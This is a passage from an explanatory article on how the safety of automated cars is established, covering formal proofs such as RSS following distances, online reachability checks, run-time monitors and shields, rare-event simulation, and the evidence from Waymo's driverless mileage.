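where x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the rear and front cars. It says that the rear car, braking at its minimum rate, would stop no farther along the road than the front car would if it braked as hard as allowed.

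The model lets both cars choose any acceleration within their limits while the gap is safe. The proof therefore covers every planner that respects the rule, and the tool doesn't need to examine the planner's search or memory. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distance is as short as possible, since with any shorter one, some sequence of allowed actions ends in a collision. They proved the same two results for cars driving towards each other in one lane. With the values above, two such cars at 20 m/s would need a gap of 130.8 metres.

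They did not prove the rules for sideways movement. Their proofs treat driving forwards and backwards as separate cases, because a car has to stop before switching between them. A car can drift left and then right without stopping, so the proofs do not carry over easily to sideways movement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had given a pen-and-paper proof for several parallel lanes, in which two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. They concluded that there are no collisions if every car follows the rules.

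Strauss and Mitsch also translated simple controllers into Python in a way that provably preserves safety. For simplicity, the translation treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers.

### Intersections

A rule for following another car does not cover a turn across oncoming traffic. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) cite tests in the CARLA simulator in which an automated driver behaved dangerously at an intersection although an RSS program was supervising it. They explain that the program essentially used the car-following rule.

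They studied a car in left-hand traffic that turns right while another car approaches from the opposite direction. Braking as hard as possible is not always a safe response to danger, because the turning car may stop in the other car's path, so they wanted to know when it is safe. They described the position, speed and response timer of each car in six small models, which a program combined. The program then worked backwards from the states in which both cars are in the area where their paths cross, and took a couple of minutes to derive a condition for safe braking. They had to supply a few simple facts, such as that the car does not move backwards.

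They then ran 23,328 simulations to test the condition, covering 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds with eight behaviours of the oncoming car for each.

| | Condition holds | Condition does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| At least one collision | 0 | 558 |
| No collision | 2,296 | 62 |

The condition flagged every dangerous combination, and only 62 of its 620 warnings were unnecessary. But the simulations could not test the proof's main assumption, because they also assumed that the oncoming driver brakes at 5 m/s² within 0.3 seconds of the turning car entering the shared area. Many human drivers would take a second or more to respond.

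### The blame objection

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) doubt, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, that anyone can properly separate crashes that are the car's fault from those that are not. They expect the attempt to produce logical contradictions, subjective judgements of fault and "combinatorial growth in specification complexity". In their example, an out-of-control truck approaches from behind, and the car can escape only by running a red light. Whether running the light is correct depends on how much it endangers other people and whether the specification forbids it.

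An engineer could add an exception to the red-light rule, but that exception would need its own exceptions, for instance if somebody is on the crossing ahead. If ten yes-or-no circumstances can each affect what the car should do, there are 1,024 combinations to consider. The state explosion would then reappear in the property engineers are trying to prove. O'Kelly and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of an accident in normal traffic, which requires no judgement about blame.

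In their account of RSS, Haydon and colleagues split the safety claim into a theorem and an assumption. The theorem is that no collisions occur if all vehicles follow the rules, and the assumption is that they do. Proving the theorem requires no judgement about who is at fault in a crash. Haydon and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because authorities can impose the rules on manufacturers as standards, and because the rules for pedestrians are very mild, such as not jumping onto a motorway.

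This answers the point about subjective fault better than the one about growth. Haydon and colleagues write that somebody has to derive and prove an RSS rule for each driving scenario. The pairwise calculations stop the work from growing quickly with the number of cars, but not with the number of road layouts and special circumstances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also found that contradictions can return where roads with different shapes meet. In one of their examples, a car should continue along one route because of one neighbour and along a different route because of another. They had to add definitions for such places.

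With automatic derivation, each new rule takes less work, but people still have to decide which scenarios to include. RSS does have a general rule for emergencies like the one with the truck. If another driver breaks the rules, the car must try to avoid a crash, as long as it keeps to its basic duties towards everyone else. This rule covers many cases without a list of exceptions, but it doesn't specify when the car may run a red light to avoid a crash.

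### When perception breaks the assumption

The RSS formula uses true distances and speeds, but the rear car has only its measurements. If it measures the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20, it calculates a safe distance of 35.1 metres, which is 5.3 metres too short. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car, following at that distance, reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule allows, they collide at 6.5 m/s. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition stopped holding when the rear car moved closer than the true safe distance.

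If a perception contract limits this error to 2 m/s, engineers can subtract 2 m/s from the measured speed before applying the formula. A margin like this doesn't help if the detector misses the car in front.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to be able to detect every object. They argue that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would then be enough for validation against a target of one fatality in 10⁹ hours. If each system misses a dangerous object once in 32,000 hours and the misses are independent, both fail in the same hour only about once in 10⁹ hours. But if one miss in a hundred has a cause that also makes the other system fail, such as heavy spray, both fail about once in 3.2 million hours, which is over 300 times too often. The shorter road test therefore depends on an assumption of independence that is itself hard to test.

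### Checking while driving

A check made while the car is driving can start from the current situation and look only a few seconds ahead, whereas a proof made before the car leaves the factory has to cover every situation it might encounter. Althoff and Dolan (2014) developed this idea for cars in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. A planner proposes a trajectory, and a separate program computes everywhere the car could be while following it, allowing for disturbances, and everywhere other road users could be at the same times. If the two sets never overlap, the trajectory is safe for the period checked.

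This alone would not be enough, because the car could be safe for three seconds and then have no way to avoid a crash. The checked trajectory therefore ends in a safe condition, such as a stop in a suitable place. While the car follows one verified plan, the planner proposes the next. If the new plan passes the check in time, the car switches to it. Otherwise, the car performs the braking manoeuvre at the end of the old plan. A series of checks that each cover a few seconds can keep the car safe for the whole drive, as long as it starts with a verified plan and the assumptions about other people hold.

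Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, and a new plan would keep that speed for half a second and then brake at 6 m/s². The car would stop after 2.2 seconds and 13.3 metres. A pedestrian stands 4 metres to the side of the last metre of this path. If we assume she moves at no more than 1.5 m/s, she can cover at most 3.3 metres before the car stops, so the plan passes. If we assume she might run at 3 m/s, she could be in front of the moving car, so the plan fails and the car brakes. We therefore still have to choose between excluding real behaviour and stopping too often.

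The check is small. With five pedestrians and time steps of a tenth of a second, the program needs about 110 tests of whether two areas overlap.

| Source of states | How the check avoids it | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions and speeds | Uses only the current measurements | A measurement is wrong by more than the allowed margin |
| The planner's rules and memory | Checks the plan, not the planner | The checking program has a fault |
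| Length of the drive | Looks ahead only until the car has stopped | The car stops somewhere dangerous |
| People's intentions | Allows any movement within a limit | Somebody exceeds the limit |
| Combinations of pedestrians | Computes one area for each person | The detector missed somebody |
| Weather | Uses a braking rate for current conditions | The road is more slippery than the car assumes |

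Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to city traffic in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*. They assumed that other road users could do anything the traffic rules allow, and their program prepared a fallback manoeuvre for dangerous situations. In tests on recorded traffic, the car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored all other road users. The planner's quality then mainly affects how often the car needs the fallback manoeuvre.

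This protection fails if the detector misses a pedestrian. The program computes no area for her, so the car can hit her even though the program has correctly proved that the plan avoids everyone on its list. Engineers can guard against people hidden behind a van by assuming that somebody is always there. If the van's edge is 1.5 metres from the car's path, a person walking out at 1.5 m/s takes one second to reach the path. As in the earlier calculation, the car avoids hitting her with its front if it can always either stop short of her or get past before she reaches its path. With a response time of half a second and the same brakes, it can do this at up to 6 m/s, because at that speed it needs 6 metres to stop and would travel 6 metres in the second she takes to reach its path. If she might run at 3 m/s, no speed is safe. Engineers cannot extend this precaution to people in plain view whom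 the detector might miss, because the car would have to assume a pedestrian at every point of an apparently empty road.

If a check assumes that every tracked object could move in any direction, wrong labels do less harm, as long as the car knows that something is there. In the Tempe crash, such a check would not have depended on labeling the woman correctly, although the car would still have had to be able to brake by itself.

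### Getting somewhere as well as staying safe

A car that can always stop safely may still never reach its destination. *Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that changes lanes or enters an intersection only if the car can avoid a collision and still reach all its later goals. The program computes forwards to find where the car might collide, and backwards from each goal along the route to find the states from which the car can still reach that goal.

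To make this fast enough, they used a simple model of the car's motion and treated its difference from a more accurate model as a disturbance of limited size. They proved safety and liveness and tested the program on small car-like robots. The guarantees hold when the remaining components, including perception, work normally. The method covers only intersections where every driver has to stop, because other intersections would need additional rules or information about the traffic lights.

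Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, try to guarantee progress for every car at once, which RSS does not do. In their model, each car always reserves enough room to brake to a stop. Cars ahead decide first, and cars settle conflicts over lane changes by exchanging messages. No car has to search the joint actions of all the others, which grow exponentially in number as cars are added. The researchers proved that the cars stay safe in all traffic and make progress in sparse traffic.

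The assumptions are correspondingly strong. All road users are cars of the same type that follow the same protocol, and each car knows the full state and intentions of every other car within a certain region around it. Cai and colleagues calculate how large this region must be for a safe decision, which gives engineers a concrete requirement for the sensors. But the proof does not apply if even one human driver on the road departs from the protocol.

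A small robot can also run a model checker on board. In *Real-time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) used a purpose-built checker on a robot's low-powered computer to plan several steps around obstacles that the robot's lidar detected. Each search covers only the robot's immediate surroundings, so it can stay small enough to run while the robot moves. The method shares the main weakness of the online checks, since it cannot plan around an obstacle that the lidar does not detect.

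### Monitoring the assumptions

A *run-time monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether the conditions of a proof still hold. Strauss and Mitsch used the tool ModelPlex to derive such monitors from their verified model. Each monitor compares two successive states and checks whether the model allows the step between them. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating when it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised the alarm at that moment, when correct braking could still have prevented the collision that followed.

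A monitor can also detect that another driver has broken an assumption. For example, the car in front might brake at 10 m/s² although the proof allows only 8. If the rear car's monitor detects this within a tenth of a second, and the car takes another half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the 4 assumed in the proof, it stops within 40.5 metres. It has 60.4 metres available, so it avoids a crash. The warning helps here because the rear car can brake harder than the proof assumes. If the proof had already relied on the car's full braking strength, the warning could have come too late.

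Engineers can therefore make a proof more useful by choosing assumptions that the car can check in time. In *Introspective Environment Modeling* (2019), Seshia proposes using an algorithm to find such assumptions. It would analyse the system to determine what the environment must do for the guarantee to hold, and look for conditions that the system can monitor efficiently. For example, the car could check that nobody near the crossing moves faster than 1.5 m/s, since it already measures speeds, but it could not check that a pedestrian does not intend to cross, because no sensor measures intentions.

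Monitors depend on perception too. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor's input shows an empty road both before and after the step. The model allows an empty road to stay empty, so the monitor raises no alarm. A separate sensor could reveal the error, but only if it does not fail for the same reason.

### Shields

A *shield* blocks dangerous actions before a machine takes them, whereas a monitor reports a problem. Most shields are designed on the assumption that the machine's estimate of its state is correct. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for a machine whose estimate may be wrong.

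The method starts with an ordinary shield. For each state and action, a model checker computes the lowest achievable probability of failing within the next five steps, and the shield allows the action only if this probability is below a limit. Conformal prediction then makes the perception network report a set of possible states instead of a single one. For new images from the same source as the test images, this set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The combined shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state in the set.

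Suppose an aircraft is near the left edge of a taxiway and pointing left, so only a right turn is safe. If the network cannot rule out that the aircraft is near the right edge and pointing right, where only a left turn is safe, then no action is safe in both cases. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck. The aircraft could then stop or alert a person, but their model does not include these responses.

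They tested the shield on a simulated robot standing in for a taxiing aircraft, with five sideways positions, three headings and 5,500 camera images. Compared with a shield that used only the network's single best guess, the new one generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. At 95% confidence, it could also complete more runs successfully. At 99% and above, the sets grew so large that the robot often got stuck, which accounts for part of the drop in failures.

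The paper proves a limit on the probability of failure only for perfect perception and a machine that never gets stuck, and it has no matching proof for the experiments. If the shield allows a failure probability of up to λ for each action, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. Even for the strictest setting tested, λ = 0.1, this limit reaches 96% after 30 steps.

A guarantee for imperfect perception is harder to give because the shield changes where the robot goes, and so which pictures it takes. The conformal guarantee may not hold for these new pictures. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting pictures with the shield switched on and repeating the process, but they leave this and the proof to future work.

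The shield can also bring back the state explosion, because it is computed for sets of states. Fifteen states form 32,767 non-empty sets, and the 180 states of a single pedestrian at the crossing form about 10⁵⁴. The software can avoid listing them all by computing the shield only for the sets that occur while it runs.

### What published guarantees assume

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, catalogued the assumptions behind published guarantees for machines that combine software with physical processes. They selected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, with 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions, about four per paper, and 321 guarantees.

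They looked for assumptions behind words and phrases such as "assume", "given" and "provided that", and left out any that were unfalsifiable. They restated each one, tried to write it as a formula, and recorded what happens if it fails. They then developed 14 labels for types of assumption, refining them until new examples fitted without changes. An assumption could have several labels, so the shares below are fractions of the 637 labels assigned. To check consistency, they labelled 10 to 20% of the material twice.

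| Type of assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The model, including how it simplifies the system and where it is valid | 53.8% |
| External conditions, such as other agents, faults and the tools used | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, starting states, timing and limits of the controls | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, accounting for 27% of guarantee labels, but assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for performance or feasibility. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers leave the link between perception and safety unstated. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only for certain starting states, and that papers rarely state their assumptions about neural networks.

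These shares describe the selected papers and may not represent the whole field. Li and colleagues excluded research on interaction with people, which helps to explain why faults and human behaviour together accounted for only about 2% of the labels. Some assumptions about perception were also implicit in broader assumptions about the model. A low count can therefore mean that the proofs did not need an assumption or that researchers did not state it.

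Li and colleagues ask researchers to describe and test what their proofs require of sensors and perception. They cite as a good example a safety proof that allows at most k missing measurements in any m consecutive ones. A machine can monitor this condition when a sensor fails to deliver a reading, because it can detect that an expected reading did not arrive. But a camera that delivers every picture on time satisfies the condition even if the detector misses a pedestrian in all of them.

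## What can be learned by sampling and searching for failures instead?

Engineers can also run the closed loop many times and estimate how often it fails. This proves nothing about the runs they did not try, but it avoids the state explosion because the estimate's accuracy does not depend on how many states the loop has.

### Why the number of states drops out

In the *Monte Carlo* method, a computer draws the weather, the starting positions and other people's behaviour at random from an assumed distribution, simulates the run, and records 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a run fails with probability p, the average of N independent records has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error

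e = √((1 − p)/(Np)), so N ≈ 1/(pe²) when p is small.

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% requires 10⁶ × 100, or 100 million, runs. These contain about 100 failures, and the relative error is one divided by the square root of that number. About one estimate in three would still be off by more than 10%. Getting within 10% in 95 cases out of 100 requires about 384 million runs.

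The formula does not depend on the number of states. At the crossing with five pedestrians, a ten-second run with ten decisions per second passes through about 100 states, so 100 million runs visit at most 10¹⁰ of the 1.5 × 10¹⁵ combinations, or fewer than one in 100,000. The computer that needed 48 years to visit every state would finish these runs in under three hours. A sixth pedestrian would multiply the state space by 180 but make each run only slightly slower to simulate. The amount of simulation needed rises with the car's safety, since a car that fails a thousand times less often needs a thousand times as many runs.

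### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* applies this method to properties written in temporal logic. *Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A simulator produces a random run, a checker tests whether the run satisfies the property, and a statistical program repeats this until the estimate is accurate enough. Every simulated run has to end, so the property checked is whether the car crosses within a given number of seconds.

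The user chooses ε and δ, and the probability that the estimate differs from the true probability by more than ε is then at most δ. A standard formula for the number of runs that guarantees this is N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 18,400 runs are enough for any model. But ε is an absolute error, and one percentage point is too coarse for a crash that happens once in a million runs. Reducing ε to one in ten million raises N to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ runs. This is far more than in the earlier calculation because the formula also covers probabilities near one half, where results vary most.

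Quilbeuf and colleagues tried the method on a program that takes a car through an intersection while another driver may or may not follow the traffic rules. The car avoided stopping in the middle of the intersection with a probability of about 0.9. The property they checked could not distinguish sensible emergency stops from faults in the other 10%, so they proposed more detailed properties.

A series of runs without any failure also gives an upper bound on the failure probability p. The chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5% if p is 3/N, so engineers can state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N. After 100 million successful runs, the bound is three in 100 million for the simulated distribution of traffic.

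### Counting miles on real roads

The same calculation applies to test drives. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the distance is

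n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

With C = 0.95 this gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

A car can easily fail this test even if it is safer than a human driver. If its true death rate were half the human one, 275 million miles would contain 1.5 deaths on average, and the chance of none would be only 22%. After one death, the distance needed for the same claim rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate itself to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars.

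*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo derived their mileage requirements from the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, because the formula for zero failures uses no Gaussian approximation. It also matters little for an estimate based on 96 deaths.

### Making failures more common

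*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting the result for this. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 runs into the road, and the car hits one in 100 of those who do, so it hits someone in one encounter in a million. Engineers make the pedestrian run in half of all simulations, and the car then hits someone in about one run in 200. Each of these collisions counts as 1/5,000 of a collision, because the simulation made running 5,000 times too common. About 20,000 runs give the same accuracy as 100 million runs without importance sampling.

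This works only if the engineers know which conditions cause collisions. Suppose low sun also causes a collision in one ordinary encounter in a million. The true collision rate is then two in a million, but there is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 ordinary encounters in the sample includes such a collision. In that case, the engineers would report a rate of one in a million, half the true rate, with an estimated error of about 10%.

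Finding no collisions in the 20,000 runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. The engineers can conclude only that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. This bound is twice as high as the one from 20,000 ordinary simulations, because each ordinary encounter now represents two.

O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to search for dangerous situations. They simulated a tested car among five others on two kilometres of a Californian motorway, and used videos of real traffic to train neural networks that drove the other cars. Their *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of runs and selects the most dangerous 1%, judged by how close in time the tested car came to a collision. It then shifts the distribution towards these runs and repeats. Finally, it samples from the learned distribution and weights each result. In that distribution, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind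 it drove 20% faster.

The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive simulation, but the gain in accuracy was sometimes smaller. For one very dangerous kind of event, 1.3 million naive runs gave a rate of 12.4 per million, with a standard error of 3.1 per million. With 100,000 runs each, the standard error was 14.1 per million for naive simulation and 8.9 for the new method. But with the settings the paper describes, the new method had already used 500,000 runs to learn its distribution. With the same total of 600,000 runs, naive simulation would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million, by the formula above. The method did better on a car that steered by camera, where it used only 20,000 runs for learning and then found up to 18 times as many dangerous events as naive simulation.

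### OpenPilot in simulation

Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI, in the CARLA simulator. They counted the learning runs when they compared their method with naive simulation.

Their method starts with *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into several common ones. The program simulates a batch of runs, discards the safest, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the more dangerous ones. It repeats this with stricter thresholds until the runs count as failures. The probability of failure is the product of the fractions that pass each threshold. If a tenth of the runs pass each threshold, six thresholds are enough for a failure probability of one in a million. About 32,000 runs would then give a relative error of 10%, if the altered copies were as informative as independent runs.

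The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures to sample many more. Together, the two steps needed about a hundredth as many simulations as the naive method for the same confidence. But for events more common than about one in 1,000 runs, naive simulation was more efficient than splitting.

They estimated that OpenPilot failed about once in 10,000 runs. Each run lasted ten seconds at roughly 20 m/s, so this is about one failure per 1,250 miles. This is not an accident rate for real cars, because it includes near misses in which a collision was less than 0.1 seconds away, and the simulation lacked both the radar that most of these cars carried and the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The estimate is also for the 2019 software.

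Most of the failures involved direct sun or heavy rain. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car in front. The planner made poor use of this information and accelerated into the car. Neither program had failed badly on its own, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

Splitting can also miss failures. If it stops making progress before it reaches a collision, the reason may be that collisions are extremely rare, or that small changes to the runs it kept never produce a run that crashes.

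### Searching for a single failure

*Falsification* ignores how likely each run is and looks for any run that violates the property. Most methods score each run by how close it came to failing, such as by the smallest distance between the car and an obstacle, and use the scores to choose what to simulate next. One common technique, *Bayesian optimisation*, builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the inputs. Genetic algorithms combine and alter the most dangerous inputs found so far.

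*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) treats the search for failures as a planning problem over a "meta-system", in which each state is a complete environment together with the run it produced. An action changes the environment, for example by moving an obstacle, and the goal is any state in which the car fails. Robots already plan with algorithms that explore huge spaces by growing a tree of possible moves, and the same algorithms can search for a failure.

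This also saves simulation time. If the car's sensor first detects the moved obstacle 20 seconds into the run, the first 20 seconds stay the same, and the simulator can continue from there.

The researchers tested the idea on a small simulated car with a lidar and a neural network that steered it along a winding track. The search had to place three round obstacles so that the car crashed. The table gives averages over 20 attempts.

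| Method | Tests, short track | Tests, medium track | Tests, long track | Simulated control steps, long track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 84 | 182 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 193 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 123 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Planning, simplified version | 57 | 96 | 110 | 7,518 |

The advantage grew with the length of the track. But these failures were not rare, since random placement found one after 240 tests even on the long track. A method that halves the work at one failure in 240 may save much more, or nothing, at one in a million. Elimelech and colleagues do not claim that planning will always do better, and expect different methods to suit different problems. The obstacles also stood still, so the experiment did not test searching over other people's reactions.

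If falsification finds no failures, engineers have not proved the system safe. They also cannot derive a bound on the failure rate, such as 3/N, because the search did not draw its runs from real traffic. Norden and colleagues add that successful searches often return exotic scenarios that do not help engineers decide what to fix first. A proof must still cover every such scenario that the environment model allows.

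### Evidence from driverless fleets

Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation assumed a fleet of a hundred test cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, now reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in that calculation. The company compares the number of crashes its cars have been in, whoever was at fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

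| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 88 | 169 |

The numbers in the first row are calculated from the published difference and percentage. Chance alone cannot explain the gap. With three serious crashes observed, the 95% interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is 85% below the human figure.

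The evidence about deaths alone is weaker. The RAND standard requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's comparison groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes. If we know only that at most three crashes were fatal, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of fatal crashes is 2.9 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09 deaths that Kalra and Paddock used.

The human figures are also estimates. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes with human drivers go unreported, leaves out motorways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These choices are unlikely to account for the whole difference. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

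Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed part of the data, covering about 50 million driverless miles, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. They counted 64 driverless crashes serious enough for a police report. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. No mileage was available for the other companies, so little can be concluded about their safety from crash counts alone.

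Waymo's cars drove these miles on public roads, mostly as taxis. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives cannot demonstrate a low death rate *before* release, and the fleet's record does not contradict that.

### When the sample no longer fits

All these results depend on the distribution the runs were drawn from. In the importance-sampling example, if the assumed share of pedestrians who run into the road is a hundred times too high, the estimated collision rate is too, and more simulation cannot correct this. Norden and colleagues point out that their estimates are unbiased only if the simulated traffic is realistic.

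Fleet data do not depend on the assumed distribution, but they represent only the places where the fleet has driven. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A record from Phoenix would therefore be a poor basis for a claim about San Francisco, even if the car were unchanged.

However, the car changes as companies update its software. A December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes the best case for claims based on miles driven as "invariance of everything", in which all the evidence collected is still relevant. Waymo's results have been steady so far. Its study at 56.7 million miles found a 92% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, and the reduction was 93% at 271.3 million miles. But these totals combine many software versions, so a recent change for the worse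 would barely show.

How long a fleet must drive to validate a new version depends on the claim being tested. At 4 million miles a week, it would take less than four weeks without a serious crash to show that the version beats the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. It would take about 68 weeks without one to show that the version is no worse than the fleet's own past rate, and by then the version would probably be out of date. Simulations can be repeated after every update, but their results again depend on the assumed distribution.

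Sampling also has difficulty capturing how people react to automated cars. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic videos contain no information about this. Their simulated drivers respond to the tested car the way people respond to one another. A fleet's record includes real reactions to automated cars, but only to the current policy and with the current number of cars. Like recordings of pedestrians, it can go out of date when the policy or people's habits change.

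### What a regulator learns

A regulator who has to approve a car could receive a bound from sampling, a proof under stated assumptions, or both.

| | Bound from sampling | Conditional proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Failures are rarer than a given rate, with 95% confidence, in traffic like the sample | The modelled car never fails in any traffic that meets the assumptions |
| Reckless driver nearby | Covered at the rate seen in the sample | Not covered if the driver breaks an assumption |
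| Pedestrian the detector misses | Covered if the sample includes such misses | Covered only if the perception model allows them |
| New city | Needs new data | Still valid if the assumptions hold there |
| New planner | Needs new data | Needs a new proof, or a check that the old conditions still hold |

O'Kelly and colleagues regard verification and sampling as complementary. Verifying parts of the system gives some reason to expect safe driving even when traffic changes, while sampling can find dangerous scenarios that a proof excludes because someone else would be to blame.

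A proof can also reduce the number of test miles a regulator needs. The mailing-list post suggests asking how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose proofs and tests make a regulator 90% confident that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, with the only alternative being twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the regulator should be almost 99% confident, although the RAND formula requires 275 million miles for 95% confidence. A regulator who started at 50% would reach only 89%, so the result depends heavily on whether the proofs and tests justified the initial confidence.

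Sampling can test the assumptions of a proof. If a proof rules out collisions whenever its assumptions hold, collisions can be no more frequent than violations of the assumptions. For example, engineers could measure how often the car in front brakes harder than a following-distance proof allows. If this happens once in 10,000 miles, about a million miles are enough to estimate the rate to within 10%. But the resulting bound, one collision in 10,000 miles, is far too weak. To bound collisions at one in 100 million miles this way, engineers would have to show that violations are equally rare, which takes as many miles as counting the collisions themselves.

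Ordinary cars can collect these measurements before any automated car is on the road, and the measurements remain useful after a software update as long as the new software does not change how other people drive.
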